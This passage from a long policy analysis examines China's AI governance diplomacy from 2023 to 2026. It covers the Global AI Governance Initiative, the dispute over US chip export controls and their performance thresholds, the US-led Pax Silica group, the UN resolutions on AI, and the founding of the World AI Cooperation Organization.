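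Zhang Jun had used more vivid language at the Security Council in July. He wanted to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments" (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). The Initiative does not provide for such a pause, explain how control might fail, set a level of risk at which developers must stop, or specify who would check them. Chinese agencies took up such technical questions later.

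"Control" also has several meanings in Chinese policy. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* in 2026 that "controllability" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The phrase in this clause, 人类控制 ("human control"), is narrower because it refers to people controlling machines. The clause therefore does warn about loss of control, though it doesn't develop the warning. But a system that officials can monitor and trace is also easier to censor, and the clause doesn't distinguish between monitoring to keep AI under human control and monitoring to censor it.

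### What the missing word does and does not prove

The word "hegemony" does not appear in the Initiative's English text. The Chinese text also lacks the equivalent, 霸权, and even the character 霸, which the foreign ministry had used three times in the title of its February report. Chinese officials did use the term elsewhere that year. In July, Zhang Jun accused others of "seeking technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing foreign technology. The UN record of his speech refers to "certain developed countries", but *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) has "a certain developed country", which points more plainly at the United States. In his November speech on the internet, Xi opposed "seeking hegemony" in cyberspace.

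The drafters probably left out the word "hegemony" on purpose, most likely because they wanted other governments to support the Initiative and few would sign a denunciation of Washington. They kept the complaint about technological monopolies, which readers who know the February report will recognise. Lu Chuanying did use the word in his commentary, writing that AI must not become a tool for particular countries to consolidate their "technological hegemony" (科技霸权).

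The Initiative does not rank the dangers either. Its introduction refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" without calling any of them the worst, and nothing in the text suggests that the clauses are in order of importance. Chinese specialists have interpreted its priorities differently. Lang Ping sees its main purpose as preventing risks from AI, and her examples are fake news, privacy and intellectual property. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, stresses the balance between development and security, and warns against a winner-takes-all outcome. Lu gives much more attention to Western blocs. If Beijing had a settled view that hegemony was the greatest danger, scholars at state institutions would probably agree on it more closely.

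Some evidence points the other way. The foreign ministry's launch-day summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), includes the objection to exclusive groups among the "core components". It omits the clause on sovereignty and the demand for human control, though it keeps the aim of making AI "controllable". China also blames other states for exclusion and interference, whereas it treats human control mainly as a task for developers. The complaints about states are therefore more political, because a government can blame a rival for export controls but has nobody obvious to blame if a machine escapes control. That does not necessarily make them more important to Beijing.

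The Initiative therefore shows that domination through a lead in AI was one outcome China wanted to prevent in 2023, but it does not support the claim that this was the outcome China most wanted to prevent.

### Reception

Western analysts disagreed about how much the text offered. The Diplomat called it "more a collection of vague proposals than concrete policy recommendations", and doubted that Washington and its allies would endorse anything that looked like a China-led order. Huang was more hopeful. He thought China had moved from lofty statements on ethics to practical matters of risk, on which democracies could work with it without compromising on values. His view gained some support when China and the United States both signed the Bletchley summit's declaration, although the signatories left the actual policies to each country.

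China later based a UN resolution and an international organisation on the Initiative's principles, and its diplomats still draw on the equality clause. Minlu Zhang (2024), in *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide*, reports that Fu Cong, Zhang Jun's successor, told the Security Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". The Chinese government resubmitted the Initiative's text for a November 2025 UN panel on science and technology, as *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

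Developing countries, the audience China most wanted, have been selective about its approach to AI. DFRLab counts Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba among the partners that align with Beijing on AI, but also finds growing concern about surveillance, debt and dependence on Chinese suppliers. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, does not think developing countries have accepted China's vision wholesale. In his account, many of their governments use Chinese AI products, attend Chinese training and are willing to consider a state-centred approach, but also see value in human rights safeguards.

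Dependence on Chinese models is a particular problem for the Initiative because it is a text about sovereignty. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, points out that a country adopting these models also ties its economy to their architecture and hardware requirements. The Initiative is also limited in whom it covers, since it gives equal rights to "all countries" and Beijing does not regard Taiwan as one. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, describes Taiwan's effort to build a language model on Taiwanese data to rely less on Chinese ones, and finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this.

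## The dispute over chip export controls and "small yard, high fence"

The most concrete grievance behind the equality clause in China's 2023 Initiative was American limits on sales of advanced computer chips. Washington describes these export controls as a narrow measure to keep the Chinese military from getting the computing power that AI needs, while Beijing describes them as a widening effort to hold back Chinese technology in general. The record supports part of each account. The United States has extended the controls several times, mostly to close gaps in its earlier rules, but it has also relaxed them, and it has never found a way to separate military computing from civilian computing.

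### The American case

Two American researchers, Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, used the phrase "small yard, high fence" in a 2018 article for *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted Washington to guard a few sensitive technologies strictly and leave the rest open to trade and research. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later adopted the phrase for the chip controls. In an April 2023 speech, he denied that the controls were a "technology blockade" and said they covered a "narrow slice of technology" and a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily.

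The argument depends on the chips having both civilian and military uses. A processor that trains a chatbot can also train software to pick out targets in satellite images or help simulate a nuclear weapon. Once a company in China owns the chip, American officials cannot easily find out who uses it, and Chinese policy encourages private firms to share technology with the armed forces. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore restricts exports of the most capable chips to all Chinese buyers.

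Sullivan gave another reason in September 2022, three weeks before the first major rule. He said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim is harder to reconcile with a small yard than keeping particular chips from weapons designers, because it has no obvious stopping point.

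Chinese officials adopted the phrase as 小院高墙 ("small courtyard, high wall") and use it only as a criticism. Foreign minister Wang Yi warned in March 2024 that building such walls around AI would be a historic mistake. That November, Xi told Biden in Lima that "small yard, high fence" was not how a major country should behave.

### How the controls work

An American exporter must check what a product can do, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Any of these can mean the sale needs a licence. BIS may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For the most capable chips bound for China, it has usually started from a presumption of refusal.

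Most of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Washington claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses both, so the rule also stops Chinese designers such as Huawei from having their best chips made at TSMC. Beijing calls this "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one state applies its law to business between others.

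### Why the A100 was caught and the A800 was not

BIS issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips. BIS calculated the processing score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling.

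Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore met both conditions and needed a licence.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor and score of 4,992, but with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 met only one of the conditions for restriction, so Nvidia could sell it freely.

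BIS had included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so slow links leave them idle. But a one-third cut in link speed can reduce useful work by less than a third, because engineers can rearrange the computation so that the chips exchange less, and the links hardly matter for smaller jobs.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, so the controls now covered the A800. BIS also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling several smaller chips to be used together. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

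| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

The H20 scored less than half as much as the A100, but its fast links and very fast memory made it good at running already trained models. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too.

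### Has the yard kept growing?

The A800 supports the Chinese claim, because the controls did not cover it in 2022 but did a year later. The American reply is that the purpose had not changed. BIS had meant to restrict chips with a certain amount of computing power, had measured that power badly, and corrected the measurement after Nvidia designed a chip around it. This explains the A800, but it is less convincing for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that the 2023 rule also restricted, or for BIS's extension of the licence requirement to roughly 40 more countries.

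| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top AI chips and many chipmaking tools going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Link test dropped, density test added, about 40 more countries covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Fast memory for AI chips added, and 140 more entities blacklisted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips, and controls on some models | Tighter, but not enforced |
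| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Washington says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with a share of revenue for the US government | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips as strong as Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips remotely, and five more countries covered | Mostly tighter |

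In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls by agreeing to consider applications for chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit of 4,800. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, is under the new limit. A government that only ever wanted to enlarge the yard would not have loosened them this much. But the 2022 limit had been getting stricter without any change in the text, because chips improve every year and a fixed limit covers more and more of the market.

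The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the latest tightening in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy a chip had been able to rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere, for example in Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, which is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Data centres networked to work as one count as one. Those already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

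BIS (2026) justified the rule in the same way as the 2023 correction, saying that it would stop companies from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries. The argument is reasonable, but it can be repeated indefinitely, because if the aim is to deny China computing power, each new way of obtaining it becomes a gap to close. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models (the most capable of their time) "for military and civilian purposes". This aim is much broader than the narrow slice Sullivan described.

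The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Washington can say that American companies are easier to police, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, and Beijing suspects that this is the purpose of the controls.

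BIS's one relaxation in November was to formally withdraw most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers. The rule also appears to have come out of a quarrel rather than a settled plan. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which retells a CNN report, describes divisions within the Trump administration over chip sales abroad and says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick earlier that month.

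The range of technology under US export controls grew from 2022 to early 2025, shrank for most of a year, and then grew again. Chinese officials are right about the overall direction, but they leave out the periods of loosening and the role of companies that kept designing products to fall just outside the controls.

### The commerce ministry's objections

China's commerce ministry responds to each major US rule, usually within a day, and its complaint has changed little. On 12 December 2022 it announced a case against the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO), accusing Washington of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and disrupting normal trade. The United States held that the WTO was not the place to judge national security. Beijing repeated the accusation on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS closed the A800 gap, and again in December 2024 after the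 controls on memory chips.

The ministry responded to the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, this time objecting especially to American interference in trade between China and third countries and mentioning limits on "model parameters" as well as chips. After Washington warned companies around the world against using Huawei's AI chips, the ministry went further. It said on 21 May that anyone who carried out or helped to carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. Companies in third countries could now face Chinese penalties for following the American measures and American penalties for violating them.

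In these statements, the outcome to prevent is a broken supply chain in which Washington decides who may trade with whom. The ministry blames the United States and wants it to lift the controls and return to WTO rules. It doesn't say how a government should deal with a chip that would help a rival's armed forces. WTO rules contain an exception for essential security interests, but the two governments disagree about how far a state may decide for itself when to use it.

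### The foreign ministry's answers in 2026

Foreign ministry spokespersons were less direct in 2026. According to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), Mao Ning was asked about the global AI race on 5 June and said that AI should not belong to the major countries and that "contest and rivalry" should not dominate it. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presented this as a reply to "Western media hype" about rivalry between China and the United States. Mao offered Chinese diplomacy as the alternative, including the 2023 Initiative, the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai and China's plan for an international AI organisation.

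Her principle would also limit China, which is a major country too, if it took the lead, though she did not say so. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted in the same Global Times article, undercut the picture of a divided world by saying that Chinese and American companies still worked together on models, robotics, open-source software and research.

On 16 July, the day before the Shanghai conference opened, Lin Jian said that China "opposes drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). He also called for a narrower digital divide between countries. Of the year's three answers, this one came closest to the commerce ministry's complaint, but Lin named no country or rule.

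Mao returned to the subject on 16 November, the day after the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. She called AI the "common wealth" of humanity (共同财富) and said that nobody should draw lines by ideology or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子). The Chinese financial site 金融界 carried her answer in *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), which it says was generated by AI from third-party data.

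As reported, none of the three answers contains the word "hegemony" or blames the United States by name. Mao had used the word about American chip restrictions in early 2023. Chinese policy on the controls had not softened since then, as the commerce ministry was still contesting them. The November wording is more likely due to Xi's upcoming meeting with President Trump. The June and July answers also came before a conference where Beijing wanted foreign governments to join its own organisation.

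### Access to American models

Chinese developers can be denied access to AI models as well as chips. OpenAI blocked users in China from its API in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Both were company decisions. The only broad American rule restricting access to models was the part of the Diffusion Rule that controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster lists it among the provisions that BIS withdrew in November 2026. The commerce ministry's January 2025 objection to limits on "model parameters" was about those weights, not about access to services such as ChatGPT.

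American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If distillation works well enough, a laboratory can gain some of the benefit of computing power that an American company paid for, which is one reason American officials see it as a way around the chip controls.

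None of the three 2026 answers, as reported, addresses this charge. Beijing has been more willing to speak about restrictions on Chinese models. When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025, the foreign ministry accused them of overstretching national security, a phrase the commerce ministry also uses about chips. But the cases differ, because a government that keeps a foreign chatbot off its own computers is not stopping anyone else from developing AI. China also keeps American chatbots from its public.

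### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The declaration Mao was answering came from Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that coordinates AI supply chain security. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), the United States founded it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined next.

Reports of Pax Silica's size vary because members have signed several different texts. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August 2026 and 35 of a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, signed on 15 November 2026, had ten. The State Department's release, as Targeted News Service reprinted it, says that "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants" signed. The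 nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Later totals may be higher, because 金融界 reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect two kinds of asset that support "super intelligence", the State Department's term for advanced AI. One is sensitive technology, defined as technology that a hostile actor could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage". It includes software, materials, know-how, components and the means of making them. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that run them.

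This is a very large yard. Ports are very different from chips that train military AI, and economic leverage is a different concern from military use. But protecting an asset doesn't have to mean refusing to export it. Protecting a port may only mean guarding it against sabotage or a hostile owner. The signatories also committed to reducing excessive dependence on single suppliers and dealing with economic coercion. They had reason to worry about both because China processes most of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers need and has restricted exports of some of them.

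The practical commitments are thin so far. There will be five working groups, on policy that favours innovation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the signatories left open how they will carry out their promises. In March the State Department announced that it intended to give $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Nor could it confirm an award for a planned cargo-checking system in Panama, worth up to $50 million. The article also notes that the text does not name China. Mao likewise did not name the United States the next day.

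### Is it a closed circle?

Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, said openly what Mao had implied. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". The newspaper had published another commentary, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), the day before. These articles carry less authority than a ministry statement.

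American officials reply that countries that depend on the same supply chain are entitled to protect it together. The declaration's signatories say that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reports that a senior American diplomat told a Pax Silica summit in June that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay in the hands of trusted partners. American officials are defending exclusion more than denying it, and the disagreement is over whether Washington has good grounds for deciding who can be trusted.

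Beijing's complaint about ideology is the weaker half of its case. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies without competitive national elections, and India and the UAE both belong to BRICS alongside China. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists a wider membership that includes Argentina, the Philippines and Kazakhstan, a neighbour and close partner of China. Washington is evidently choosing partners for what they can supply and whether they will align with it, not for their political systems. India's presence also makes it harder to describe the group as rich countries shutting out poor ones.

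The complaint about exclusion is stronger. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's. A country that wanted to work with both would find that demand hard to distinguish from the closed circle Mao described. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that some commentators on India's entry saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, which gave India a reason to join.

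However, membership does not guarantee access to American chips. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and the BIS rule released that weekend listed it as a diversion risk. Morrison Foerster says the rule restored licence requirements for certain country groups, and Qatar and the UAE are in one of them. Three of the ten signatories joined a partnership to protect the AI supply chain while remaining subject to controls on its most important product. This fits a hierarchy in which Washington keeps the final decision better than it fits a bloc that shares technology freely among its members and blocks everyone else. Such a hierarchy is closer to what Chinese officials mean by hegemony.

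### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, but they have not stopped them from building strong models. The best-known case is DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. V3 rivalled leading American models of the time. The H800 was faster than the A800 but had links slowed in the same way, and Nvidia could sell it to China until the 2023 rule. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the slow links by writing special code to manage traffic between the chips. Their success shows how little the 2022 link test had restrained a skilled team. It is weaker evidence about the later rules, which would have denied DeepSeek that hardware. A rented cluster of that size would score about 32 million, well over the November 2026 limit.

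DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. His remark deserves some weight because a Chinese executive has little to gain by telling Washington that its policy hurts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 because they had encouraged Chinese competitors, but the controls were also reducing Nvidia's sales, which gave him a reason to criticize them.

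Broader measurements also point to a shortage. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls, because American companies also invested far more in data centres, and Chinese developers can narrow the gap in models through published research or distillation.

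Smuggling has weakened the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Beijing has also reduced the supply of American chips. In July 2025, just after Washington agreed to allow the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it.

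Chinese manufacturers have gained customers as a result, though they cannot yet fill the shortfall in supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, but outside analysts also thought Huawei lacked the machines to make advanced chips in large numbers. In the long run, the controls may help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market, while slowing the progress of companies that have to use their products.

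There is very little public evidence on whether the controls have achieved the purpose Washington put first, which was to slow Chinese military AI. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much they have delayed it. A weapons programme needs far fewer chips than a company serving millions of users, and the Chinese state can give its armed forces priority when chips are scarce, so the shortage may well hit civilian companies hardest.

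## The 2024 UN resolution and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China could win support at the United Nations, where developing countries hold most of the seats, even though it could not make the United States sell it chips. From 2024 its diplomats promoted the claim that all states have an equal right to develop AI through a General Assembly resolution, two action plans and finally an international organisation in Shanghai. They wrote less about domination in these texts than they had in 2023, and more about training, infrastructure and shared technology.

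### Two resolutions in four months

The United States acted first, with a draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development that the General Assembly adopted as resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. China followed with resolution 78/311 on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries build and govern AI by supporting training, computing power, data and institutions. By the time the Assembly adopted it on 1 July, it had more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. Both resolutions are non-binding and were adopted without a vote.

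The texts overlap a good deal. Both cover only civilian AI, and in both the Assembly called for assistance to developing countries, including technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a UN phrase that leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse.

The UN General Assembly's March and July 2024 resolutions on AI differ mainly in what the Assembly asked governments to do. In the March resolution, which China co-sponsored, it called on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. That would limit what a government does with AI at home. In July the Assembly kept general language on human rights but concentrated on what states should do for one another, such as sharing knowledge, training people, doing research together and giving developing countries a larger part in making the rules.

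In the July text, the Assembly comes closest to the dispute over chips when it calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Beijing can cite this phrase against American export controls, but Washington could accept it because the resolution does not define discrimination and the US regards its controls as a security measure. China left out the 2023 Initiative's charges about exclusive groups and technological monopolies. An equal *right* to develop AI became a call for equal *opportunities* to benefit from it, which is easier to support because it does not imply that anyone is violating a right.

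Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, made the accusation at the press conference rather than in the resolution that 140 governments backed. He called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its constructive role. But when a reporter asked about a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, he said that China firmly opposed such measures and that they would divide the world's AI standards. He evidently thought the rule conflicted with the resolution.

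### From capacity-building to the Action Plan of July 2025

That September, Wang Yi presented China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia. The plan lists ten actions for China to take and five aims, which cover infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data and safety. Most of the actions are open-ended, but one is a promise to hold ten training courses and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. In December, China and Zambia started an informal UN caucus, called a "group of friends," to keep the subject on the agenda.

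China released its next, broader plan, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan is written as a series of appeals ("we call for", "we need to") and assigns almost no tasks to named countries.

The plan does not contain the words "hegemony" or "monopoly", and it has no equivalent of the Initiative's objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures. The closest passage is in the second point, where China calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The phrase appears in a list with joint research platforms and better coordination of regulation. Such a barrier could be an American export control, but it could equally be an incompatible technical standard or a lack of engineers.

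In the fifth point, on open-source AI, China asks for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". By specifying "non-sensitive", China now accepts on paper that some technology is sensitive and that a state may withhold it, which is also the premise of the American controls. The plan does not define "sensitive" or specify who decides, and the two governments would draw the line in very different places.

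China also softened its language on loss of control. In 2023 it had asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The 2025 plan has only the vaguer aim of "controllability", along with a point on safety that covers risk assessment, testing and emergency response. Since China toned down both the political accusation and the warning about loss of control, the omission of "monopoly" is weak evidence that Beijing had stopped worrying about American dominance. The drafters more likely wanted a text that few governments would object to.

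Premier Li Qiang was less guarded in his speech to the same conference. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. His mention of companies went beyond the usual complaint about states. He also listed chip shortages among the obstacles to progress, but he blamed nobody by name.

Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as a way to make the development and governance of AI more open, inclusive and equitable. Eleven months later, at a State Council Information Office press conference reported by CGTN (2026), officials said the proposal responded to a call from the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

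### The founding agreement

On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement by article. Its main provisions, on his reading, are these:

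| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Aims (Article 2) | Human-centred AI for all; an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for developing it; a narrower AI divide; a joint response to AI risks |
| Functions (Article 3) | Match supply and demand among members; build capacity; align strategies, rules and technical standards; support joint science and open-source AI; promote convergence with UN work. Civilian AI only |
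| Organs (Articles 5 and 6) | A Council of member states, which decides, and a Secretariat |
| Decisions (Article 7) | Consensus; if that fails, two-thirds of members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum |
| Money (Article 9) | Members' annual contributions, gifts from other sources, and revenue from projects |
| Membership (Article 10) | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
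| Entry into force (Article 15) | Three ratifications |
| Withdrawal (Article 17) | At least one year's notice |

The second aim restates the Initiative's equality clause without its accusations. Magliveras describes no tribunal or complaints procedure, so a member that objected to an export control could raise it in the Council but could not obtain a ruling. He also describes no promise by members to keep supplying one another with chips, models or data, although China complains most about being cut off from these. WAICO responds to exclusion by helping members find other suppliers.

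On paper, the voting rules are fair to small states. Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for large contributors. If WAICO had 38 members, all voting, 26 votes would pass a decision and 13 would block it. At the minimum attendance of 26, 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could pass a decision in an organisation of 29, but two-thirds of the 20-member quorum is 13.3, so 14 would be needed.

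Magliveras is more worried about the first months. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could begin with three members and a quorum of two. He warns that a single vote might then carry a decision, though this would happen only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. Two states in agreement could still decide important matters, since the early Council must adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations and set each member's contribution. States that ratify late may find that China and one or two partners have already settled these questions.

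China was the first to ratify, in a one-sentence decision by the National People's Congress Standing Committee, the legislature's permanent body, dated 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported the vote alongside new laws on Antarctica and public-interest litigation. Two more states had to ratify before WAICO could exist in law, though Xi had announced its establishment in July. The low threshold of three ratifications follows China's recent practice. The convention for the International Organization for Mediation, a dispute-settlement body China set up in Hong Kong in 2025, had the same threshold and took effect within months.

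WAICO's funding rules leave much undecided. Members will pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus one for the least developed. The Council may also take account of a member's wealth. WAICO can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. It can also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean paid services. A Chinese AI company could therefore help to fund the body that matches members with suppliers. The need for Council approval offers some protection, but poor members will find it hard to turn down money that keeps their contributions low.

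### Who joined

The 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and South Africa. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

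SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, lists WAICO's first 37 countries by region in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Two-fifths would be closer, and more than 40 percent of their combined population lives in China.

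No member of the G7 group of rich democracies has signed, and neither has India, which belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica. Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters were never much concerned with Western states and aimed at Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America. Many other governments were interested enough to attend the conference, where the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations.

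Some members are keeping ties with both camps. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica's wider membership, yet its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership in establishing WAICO. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also founding members, and in November all three came under new American licensing rules for advanced chips. They had already signed by then, so the rules cannot explain their decision to join, but the rules do give these governments another reason to want a second supplier.

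### Is the UN still the "main channel"?

In the 2025 Action Plan, China asked countries to "take the U.N. as the main channel" for AI governance. On the same day it proposed an organisation that, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, operates outside the UN system. China hosts the organisation, was the first of its ratifying states to sign, and will have more AI to offer than any other member. Critics see this as a way to borrow the UN's legitimacy for an institution that Beijing can steer.

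In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Central European think tank, Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 says China uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. He thinks WAICO can spread Chinese practice without replacing anything at the UN. It can train officials, convene governments and set standards until that practice seems normal to its members, who can then defend it in more influential places.

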